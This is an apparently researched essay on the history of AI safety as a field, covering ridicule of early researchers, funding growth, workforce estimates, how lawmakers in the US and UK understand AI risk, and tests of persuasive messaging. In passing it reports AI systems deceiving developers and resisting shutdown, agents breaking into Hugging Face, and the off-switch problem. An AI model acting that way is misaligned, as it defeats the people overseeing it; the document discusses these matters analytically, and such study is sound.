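The most detailed first-hand account is *Diary of a Doomer* by David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. As far as he knows, he was the second person to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. When he started his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, but he found that most of them hadn't considered the question. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed humans, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

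Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and got a lot of press. Krueger recalls that Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors, attributed the reported concerns to people who "read too much science fiction". Krueger replied to the lab's mailing list, defending the people who had raised the concerns, and his reply started a thread of 66 messages. He says almost everyone he talked to about the risk then mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

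Some of the mockery did mention films. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". But researchers had plenty of ways to dismiss the subject that didn't involve films. In the second part of his account, Krueger says his colleagues called Bostrom's book "philosophy" and wrote off Stuart Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI, from before machine learning took over. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

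There is less testimony that ridicule damaged careers. Krueger says he lay low at first, and that even after the open mockery faded, around 2016, researchers politely changed the subject, as if he belonged to a cult. He still got his training and went on to lead a research group. The people who could best confirm any such damage are those who gave up on the subject, and they have had little reason to write about it.

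The early years may also seem worse in memory than they were. Krueger reprints an email he sent to the mailing list at the time, in which he told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". His later description of the same period is less cheerful.

The best account of lost applicants comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which helped pay for the research grants that followed Elon Musk's $10 million donation in 2015. It called the grant programme the field's first formal request for proposals. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, and cutting-edge topics such as deep learning were somewhat under-represented among the winners. Both would be expected if stigma deterred researchers, but the applicants who told Open Philanthropy they might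 withdraw complained about long forms and small budgets. The organisers had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask the applicants who withdrew why they had done so.

Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that some safety researchers skip peer review because writing papers takes time, and they think they may not have much of it before human-level AI arrives. This reason, which is unrelated to embarrassment, fits the present better than it fits 2013.

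Krueger's account offers some support for the last step, because he describes the loop running in reverse. In 2016 researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on, and a leading conference held its first workshop on the subject. Krueger says this brought some legitimacy, and he remembers less open hostility from about then. The published work may have made the subject more respectable, or it may have been accepted because attitudes had already softened.

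### Money since 2015

Before 2015, AI risk research had hardly any funding to lose. That changed with the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January of that year. The open letter eventually gathered more than five thousand signatures, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and Musk, who had attended the conference, gave $10 million. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

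*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced the winners on 1 July. Nearly 300 teams had applied, and 37 would share about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 each for up to three years. *Terminator Genisys* opened the same week. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015) quoted his remark, though its own headline was an example of that distraction. Tegmark's complaint was about distraction rather than disrepute, and a distracted public may ignore the real problem without making anyone ashamed to study it.

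The number of applications counts against a strong version of the stigma theory. Hundreds of researchers applied for money to work on the subject as soon as someone offered it, even though the press kept illustrating it with killer robots that year. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. But it thought significantly fewer of the early proposals were very strong than the institute had led it to expect, so stigma may still have kept away some of the best people. Many of the projects were also on topics unlikely to attract ridicule, such as the economic effects of AI or getting systems to explain their decisions.

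Musk's explanation supports part of the theory. He said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were calling safety important and he agreed with them. If support from respected researchers attracts donors, ridicule might well put them off. But Musk had publicly compared AI to summoning a demon a few months earlier, so he didn't need the researchers to persuade him of the danger.

The amounts stayed small for several years and then grew enormously. The table gives the best-documented figures, but only the last three rows form a series because the others cover different things.

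| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $7 million, over up to three years | The first Future of Life Institute grants |
| 2016 | Well under $10 million | All research on risks from superintelligent machines |
| 2017 | About $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | One funder, Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |

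The 2016 estimate comes from *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that called the work mostly neglected. The 2017 estimate, originally by the Centre for Effective Altruism, appears in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The rest come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It also approved a $160 million grant, about 18 times the 2017 estimate for the entire field, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

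Other donors are growing too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose amounts total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund, itself a small funder, calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its safety grants by 1 November. Manifund counts $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 instead of $351 million because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks in general.

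"AI safety" also covers much more than misalignment, including the security of AI companies, defences against misuse, policy work and training programmes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $34 million in 2025, of which 86% went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), but this gives little indication of how much went to research on learned goals. A much smaller fund devoted to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, gave a total of $132,000 to eight of its more than 100 applicants in its first round of 2026. Larger funders also fund work on this problem under other names, so neither figure measures the size of misalignment research.

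Governments started funding this work late and have given less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but Manifund found no breakdown of how much each gave. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military research agency, run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Its current awards are about $1.5 million each for one year. Nvidia has promised computing time, which it values at $250 million over five years, to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents.

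All of this funding is tiny next to spending on making AI more capable. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, and Manifund's entire list comes to less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough because data centres run ordinary products as well as train new models, and donors' lists leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. But no reasonable correction would bring the two figures close together.

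The growth suggests that film imagery alone doesn't hold funding down. People in 2026 still illustrate AI with the Terminator, and security experts still call the warnings "sci-fi", yet one foundation, Coefficient, has increased its giving about sixfold in two years. It attributes its urgency to rapid progress in AI, its own shorter forecasts and the prospect of new donors, and doesn't mention the subject becoming more respectable. The stigma theory fits the pattern of funders better. A few rich individuals built the field with grants that didn't need approval from a panel of professors. Public agencies, which do need that approval, were the last to fund it. But a panel might also turn down a new field simply because it has few methods and even fewer results.

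### The number of people

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them in technical research. An update in September 2025 raised the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. The technical workforce grew slowly from 2010 to about 2020 and faster after that, while the non-technical workforce began growing faster around 2023.

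These totals are rough. They count people at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss academics who do the same work under another label, and probably many Chinese groups. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge institute thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Still, such errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a near-tripling in three years.

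Stigma would distort the count as well as the field. A researcher who finds the label "AI safety" embarrassing can publish the same project as "robustness", and the count would miss that person. Some of the growth since 2020 may therefore come from researchers becoming willing to use the label.

Applications are now plentiful, at least for small grants. In 2026 the new grant programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them. Its success rate was about 6%, compared with 12% for the Future of Life Institute's first round. Organisers screened out 143 applications, so not all were serious, but reviewers endorsed 91, nearly three times the number funded. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, has made 1,276 small grants, almost all in 2026.

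Coefficient nevertheless says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its giving. Many people want $30,000 to try a project, but few can run an organisation that spends $20 million well. People with that much experience would have started out ten or fifteen years ago, so if ridicule drove anyone away then, it may be contributing to the shortage now. But the field had almost no paid jobs in 2013, which would have led to the same shortage without any ridicule.

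### Other reasons to stay away

Many researchers thought human-level AI was too far off to be worth their time, which Krueger names as the main objection in the years after the mockery faded. Bengio gives a similar account of himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), where he looks for the psychological reasons why leading researchers disagree so sharply about the danger. For most of his career, he says, the field's results "seemed so far from human capabilities" that he ignored how people might misuse the science. He adds that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control.

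Films may still be partly responsible, since a person who associates an idea with science fiction may also put it further in the future. But Krueger's own career illustrates how much the expected date matters. He had been thinking about AI since 2007 and assumed it was probably a century away. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, revised his estimate to a couple of decades, and decided in an afternoon to join a deep learning group, even though he expected the same ridicule as before.

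There was also little to experiment on. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority. In making its case, the foundation noted that the risks didn't apply to the AI systems of the time. Its 2015 grants came with a warning that the research might turn out to be useless. An ambitious student could reasonably prefer a problem with data and a way to tell whether a solution worked. Krueger thinks language models changed this, because they gave the whole field practical examples of the problems safety researchers had been describing.

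An anonymous forum post from 2026, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes the same change in one person. The writer had found Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about them, because the danger didn't feel real. The Hugging Face break-in made it feel real.

The pull of industry is another reason. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to work at a company to study the most advanced models, and that their work can feel less relevant without that access. Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power so they can compete for talent. AI companies also employ safety researchers, so people who leave universities and nonprofits for industry may still work on safety.

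Some people stayed away because they thought the work was a mistake. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, objects that the British government's AI Safety Summit that year focused on advanced systems "hundreds of years from now" and ignored harms AI had already done, such as errors that denied people state benefits. Most of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys expect such systems sooner, but a reader who shares Ahmed's priorities would choose other work with or without films about robots. Krueger calls the split between the two camps sad and thinks it began when people feared that talk of extinction would take attention from present problems.

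These explanations are hard to separate because either could produce the same small field. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers hear the misalignment argument. If it persuades 100 of them and fear of ridicule keeps half of those away, 50 enter the field. The same number enter if it persuades only 50 and ridicule deters none of them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how many persuaded people stayed out, and a survey of safety researchers can't show that because it excludes those people.

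People have reported that researchers ridiculed the subject and that some of them mentioned science fiction. Money and people arrived as the subject became respectable, but this is a correlation, and nobody seems to have produced causal evidence. Without much difficulty, researchers could send grant reviewers the same proposal under two descriptions, one about preventing AI from escaping human control and one about making software reliable, and compare the scores. Half of the reviewers would first read a news article with a Terminator picture. If the picture lowered the score only under the description about control, that would be the first solid evidence for the theory.

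### Whether fiction brought people in

Media coverage of AI risk, though distorted, may also have helped the field. Krueger says that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by the media's simplified version of Bostrom's argument, and he believes they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. In his email to the lab, he said that awareness was worth some distortion in the press. He was referring to press coverage in general, but robot pictures were part of the coverage that pushed researchers to discuss AI risk.

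There is little evidence that films recruited researchers or donors directly. Musk credited the scientists who signed the letter. Krueger credits a fellow student who admired the futurist Ray Kurzweil, then Hinton's lectures. Before college he had thought of AI as "pure science fiction, literally", and didn't know that anyone had researched it. In his case, films had made the idea familiar but kept him from seeing that he could study it, a harm that people who complain about ridicule don't mention.

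These accounts rely on memory, so they may understate the films' influence. Asking safety researchers whether they grew up on *The Terminator* wouldn't show whether the films influenced them, because most would say yes, and so would most of their colleagues who build the models and don't worry about them.

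## What lawmakers and officials understand

Politicians can take AI risk seriously without knowing how misalignment works. They vote on drug safety without knowing much pharmacology, because they trust people who do. But their understanding of the mechanism still affects which remedy they choose. A lawmaker who thinks the danger is a malicious programmer will write a different law from one who thinks training can produce goals that nobody chose.

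Three of the best-known stories about officials and AI risk date from 2023. In one, a question about extinction gets a laugh at the White House. In another, a senator takes a warning about human existence to be about jobs. In the third, a Tom Cruise film worries the president. The official transcripts and the first news report support only some of the conclusions people have drawn from these stories.

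### The White House briefing

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers safety and civil rights. Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this didn't sound good. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre and others laughed, and she remarked on Doocy's delivery.

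The official transcript marks laughter after Doocy's understatement. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* also marks laughter straight after the quotation, so it isn't clear whether people were laughing at the claim or only at the joke. At least one reporter thought the subject was light relief, and called the case of an American journalist held in Russia "a little more serious topic" when returning to it.

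Doocy also changed the claim. In the passage quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Yudkowsky says that everyone will probably die if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Doocy left out the part about superhuman AI and said this would happen without an indefinite pause. Then he asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become "self-aware", which the passage doesn't mention. Mediaite's write-up described a "robot apocalypse" caused by self-aware machines, so journalists rather than the government had turned the argument into the film plot.

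Jean-Pierre repeated that the administration had a "comprehensive process" and was taking the matter very seriously. A press secretary with nothing to announce would say that regardless of how much she understood, so the episode is better evidence of how reporters saw the subject than of what officials knew.

### Senator Blumenthal's two hearings

On 16 May 2023, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He read out Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, includes these remarks.

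Blumenthal's reading of Altman's warning about humanity's existence was strange, but he also asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered at length about jobs and said people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He had two chances to explain his warning and didn't mention extinction or loss of control either time.

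Ten weeks later, Blumenthal chaired another hearing, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as witnesses. He had read their written testimony, and his remarks were quite different this time. In the record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he spoke of human extinction and of AI that resists being turned off. He said that disaster could be "simply the result of mistakes, not malign intention", which is close to the central claim of the misalignment argument. He also said that when he tells people about the benefits of AI, what holds their attention is "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control. He said the experts' testimony reinforced those fears, and he proposed a new agency, licences for high-risk development and independent testing.

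Blumenthal's description of an AI that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off" suggests that he had missed part of the argument. In the off-switch example, nobody programs the system to resist. He may have said "in effect" to allow for this, and an opening statement is a poor test of anyone's understanding. But a lawmaker who thinks resistance has to be programmed could conclude that banning such programming would be enough.

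Other people at the July hearing had different priorities. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, listed workers, children, consumers and national security, and said the "true nightmare" was a few companies with the power of governments. Amy Klobuchar was most interested in faked election advertisements. Even Amodei, who mentioned that autonomous models might one day threaten humanity, focused his opening remarks on people misusing AI to make biological weapons, because he thought that danger was both near and severe. A senator who listened closely to him could therefore have left thinking mainly about misuse.

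### Biden and the Tom Cruise film

Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. The film's villain, the Entity, is a sentient rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", he had seen plenty more to worry about. The Associated Press published Reed's account in *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) on the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

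Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) said the film had particularly alarmed him. Both articles quote Reed's remark to the Associated Press, which makes a much weaker claim.

The original report gives better explanations for the order. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien write that he prioritised labelling AI content because of the possibility of false images and sounds. He also wanted to protect older people from scam calls that imitate a relative's voice. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned technology executives and campaigners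 several times.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause, including fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. If the president had based his policy on the film's Entity, one would expect the order to open with loss of control instead. That risk appears later, in the order's definition of especially powerful models, which includes ones that could evade human control by deception, but the Associated Press report doesn't link that clause to the film.

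### What British lawmakers knew before a briefing

These episodes involve a few famous people, but ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has met far more lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025), describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. They came in roughly equal numbers from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

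She writes that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple jobs such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anybody in the office has time to read about AI. Some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all.

Their misconceptions were much like the public's. Some people assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. García Martínez writes in her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. Blumenthal's phrase reflects the same gap.

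Other obstacles were unrelated to films. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian said that if a company built something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it. Others suspected technology bosses of exaggerating the danger to attract investment, or thought that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet had no chance of controlling something more powerful. A person could hold any of these views and still understand how misalignment works.

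ControlAI is a campaign group describing its own work, and it has reasons to present lawmakers as poorly informed before its briefings and receptive afterwards, since both help it recruit supporters and raise money. The figure of 80–85% seems to be García Martínez's impression, not the result of a test. The people she met had also agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. She does warn that politicians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she gives more weight to what they do afterwards.

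### What a signature shows

ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement that leading scientists and AI executives want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. In the first 70 or so meetings, about a third of the lawmakers signed. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft had predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The signatures count against the idea that the word alone frightens politicians away.

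The number of UK lawmakers backing a call for regulations on advanced AI passed 100 in December 2025. By the following July it was more than 125, according to Fortune (2026), or about 7% of Britain's roughly 1,700 national and devolved legislators. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that most lawmakers still hadn't heard about superintelligence and its dangers.

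García Martínez calls a public stance a verifiable sign that lawmakers understand the issue, but it verifies only that they are willing to be associated with it. She advises against opening a meeting with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make it convincing. Instead, she first shows the lawmaker the names of the scientists and executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement, then explains the reasons. ControlAI's statement also starts with those authorities and includes no explanation of why superintelligence would be dangerous, so someone could reasonably sign it on trust.

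The campaign's growth also suggests that trust matters. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians. If the first 100 supporters all came from that group, about two in three of those briefed signed, twice the early rate. Either the later briefings were much more persuasive or some people signed without one. Both explanations are consistent with lawmakers following colleagues, although García Martínez also credits her improved explanation, letters from constituents and visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes.

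*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics and recommends more funding. It credits roughly three full-time advisers with 125 signatures in sixteen months, two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill. These results are signs of influence rather than of how well lawmakers understand AI risk. ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

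A better test would ask a random sample of lawmakers, before and after a briefing, why an AI might resist being switched off. One parliamentarian's complaint shows why ControlAI doesn't use its meetings that way. Halfway through an explanation, the parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem, since they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now brings up practical steps much earlier. This is probably more effective politically, but it leaves less time to explain how the risk arises.

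### Congress in September 2026

American lawmakers encountered warnings about AI more abruptly. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares when he left. His former colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction, and Marks said this could happen within a few years. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days.

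They wanted quite different things.

| Proposal | Who backed it | What it would do about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| A human-activated "kill switch" in every AI system | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Help, provided people notice the problem and can still use the switch |
| A ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | Keep the most dangerous systems from existing wherever the ban applies |
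| A select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego, Democrat | Nothing directly, but members would have somewhere to learn about it |
| A special session of Congress | Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | Nothing directly |
| Rules for data centres | Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker of the House | Nothing |

The kill switch is the proposal that depends most on the mechanism. A switch is worth having, but it is little use if the system can block it, as in the off-switch example, or if nobody realises it needs pressing, as happened for two months with the Hugging Face agents. A law requiring a switch would therefore also need to cover monitoring, and probably tests of whether systems interfere with the switch.

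Solender also spoke to the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn a lot about AI when the select committee could "do that work for me". Congress often divides its work like this, and a specialist committee may well be the best way to handle a technical subject. But this member had reached a conclusion about Coxon while planning to leave the subject to others.

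Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and Johnson gave no sign of planning broader rules. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Whatever he understands about the risks, his view matters because Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Outside the leadership, concern crossed party lines. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Max Tegmark thought the message was finally getting through in Washington, after a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference that featured Sanders and Bannon, a right-wing media host. Tegmark has campaigned on the issue for more than a decade, so he isn't a neutral judge of its progress.

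### A delay or a halt?

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that September. According to Common Dreams, it would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until the government had safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and said he would reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress begins.

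News reports disagree about what Anthropic announced shortly before his speech. Common Dreams (2026) wrote that the company was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" for fear of losing control of them, while IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* said it would delay training its next model. The announcement was a blog post by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay. Mathur's detailed summary of the post in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* supports the IBTimes UK account. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

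Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. A reader who saw only the word "halting" would think that an AI company was frightened enough to stop, when it had postponed a project to meet a higher standard. The post does support Sanders on another point, because Amodei asked for laws that would let regulators block the training and release of models that are too risky.

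### Loss of control, jobs and billionaires

Sanders gave loss of control as his main reason. In the passages Common Dreams quotes, he moves directly from AI becoming smarter than people to AI escaping their control, relying on scientists' warnings to connect the two. He doesn't explain how a system would develop goals its makers never intended. He may know the explanation and have judged a Senate speech the wrong place for it, but the speech would make equal sense to someone picturing Skynet.

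He also pointed to recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and to security breaches by "rogue" AI agents, as possible signs of worse to come. The breaches are relevant to misalignment, but the disruptions add little to the case because neither Common Dreams nor IBTimes UK says that AI caused them.

Much of the speech was about other harms, including job losses, threats to privacy and damage to children and democracy. These concerns don't depend on misalignment, and neither does distrust of AI companies, which may be the concern most widely shared between the parties. Sanders said his critics were asking the public to trust "multibillionaires". Hawley had made much the same complaint from the right three years earlier. People can distrust the companies because they might lose control of their systems, or because of what they might do if they keep control. The physicist Chanda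 Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, takes the second view and says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming at all.

Lawmakers with these different reasons can vote together for a while, but their reasons lead to different laws. If the danger is misuse, a company could keep its model secret and check its customers. If the danger is concentrated power, secrecy makes it worse, and the government might require companies to share their models. If the danger is misalignment, neither measure is enough, because the system could do harm inside the company that built it. So it matters that Amodei's proposed rules cover training and internal use as well as release.

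Sanders finished with an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of how AI goes wrong. Perhaps his critics were right, he said, but he "would rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI companies with restaurants, which health inspectors can close if the food makes people sick. The comparison works well for independent testing but less well for a ban, since inspectors close only the restaurants that fail an inspection.

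### The case against new rules

The case for precaution is persuasive only if the precautions themselves would do fairly little harm, and opponents of new rules deny this. Jared Whitley, a columnist for the conservative site Townhall, argues that big companies can afford to comply with complicated rules while start-ups can't, so regulation would protect the companies whose bosses are asking for it. He adds that a slowdown in America wouldn't stop China, and that American export controls have already pushed Chinese firms to develop their own technology. Supporters of AI also expect it to help cure diseases and produce cleaner energy, benefits that a delay would postpone. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who worked with Lieu on the kill-switch bill, shares some of this concern. He wants "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" because "we need AI to flourish".

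The point about start-ups is a good reason to limit rules to the largest models. The strength of the China argument depends on how long a pause lasts. Amodei says that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If so, a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead, while an indefinite American ban would eventually use up all of it unless China agreed to a similar one. Opponents of the Sanders bill can fairly ask how he would get that agreement. His supporters reply that China worries about extinction too. That is a reason to negotiate, though the talks could still fail.

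Whitley also thinks Amodei is raising false alarms to promote his company. He notes that Amodei said in 2024 that superintelligent systems could plausibly arrive as early as 2025, and predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of computer code. The first statement was about what was possible, so the absence of superintelligence in 2025 doesn't refute it. The second was too early, but Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. He has an interest in saying so, but if this is true, he was wrong more about the date than the direction. Self-promotion is also a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his shares to speak.

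Whitley's account of the technology is weaker than his economics. He writes that nobody is programming real AI with any ethical constraints, unlike the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which have to obey three laws. But Amodei had told Blumenthal's hearing in 2023 that Anthropic trains its models to follow an explicit set of principles. The difficulty is that training doesn't guarantee a model will adopt them. Whitley also reassures readers that Anthropic's experiments showed limited abilities under controlled conditions, nothing like Ultron, the robot villain of the Marvel films. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to be under controlled conditions.

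He may be right that the country doesn't need new laws for most of the harm AI does. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of big technology companies, in support. Existing law covers fraud, and a company can sue when somebody damages its systems. But courts mostly act after the damage, once there is a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. That is little use against a disaster that people can't reverse, so the argument that existing law is enough works only for someone who already thinks such a disaster is very unlikely.

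## Which messages change minds

Campaigners for stricter rules on AI most need to persuade people who think a disaster is very unlikely, but they disagree about which message should come first. Some start with extinction because they fear it most, while others start with lost jobs or harm to children because they think more people will listen. Since 2022, researchers and campaign groups have tested both kinds of message, usually by showing people a text and then asking what they believe or would be willing to do.

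### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared extinction directly with other dangers in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI risk.

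The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The aim was to find which messages would "mobilise" people to sign a petition or contact their representative, but participants only picked messages on a screen and did not sign anything.

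Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but the results section puts it last or second-last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the overall ranking probably isn't due to chance. But each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

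This kind of test also measures only relative appeal. A respondent who finds all four messages moving still has to call one the least compelling. If 12 in 100 people would sign a petition after reading the jobs messages and 11 in 100 after reading the extinction messages, the extinction messages could still rank last.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result. They suggest that people push away reminders of their own death, and that people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. They also suggest that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers admit that these ideas are borrowed from other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

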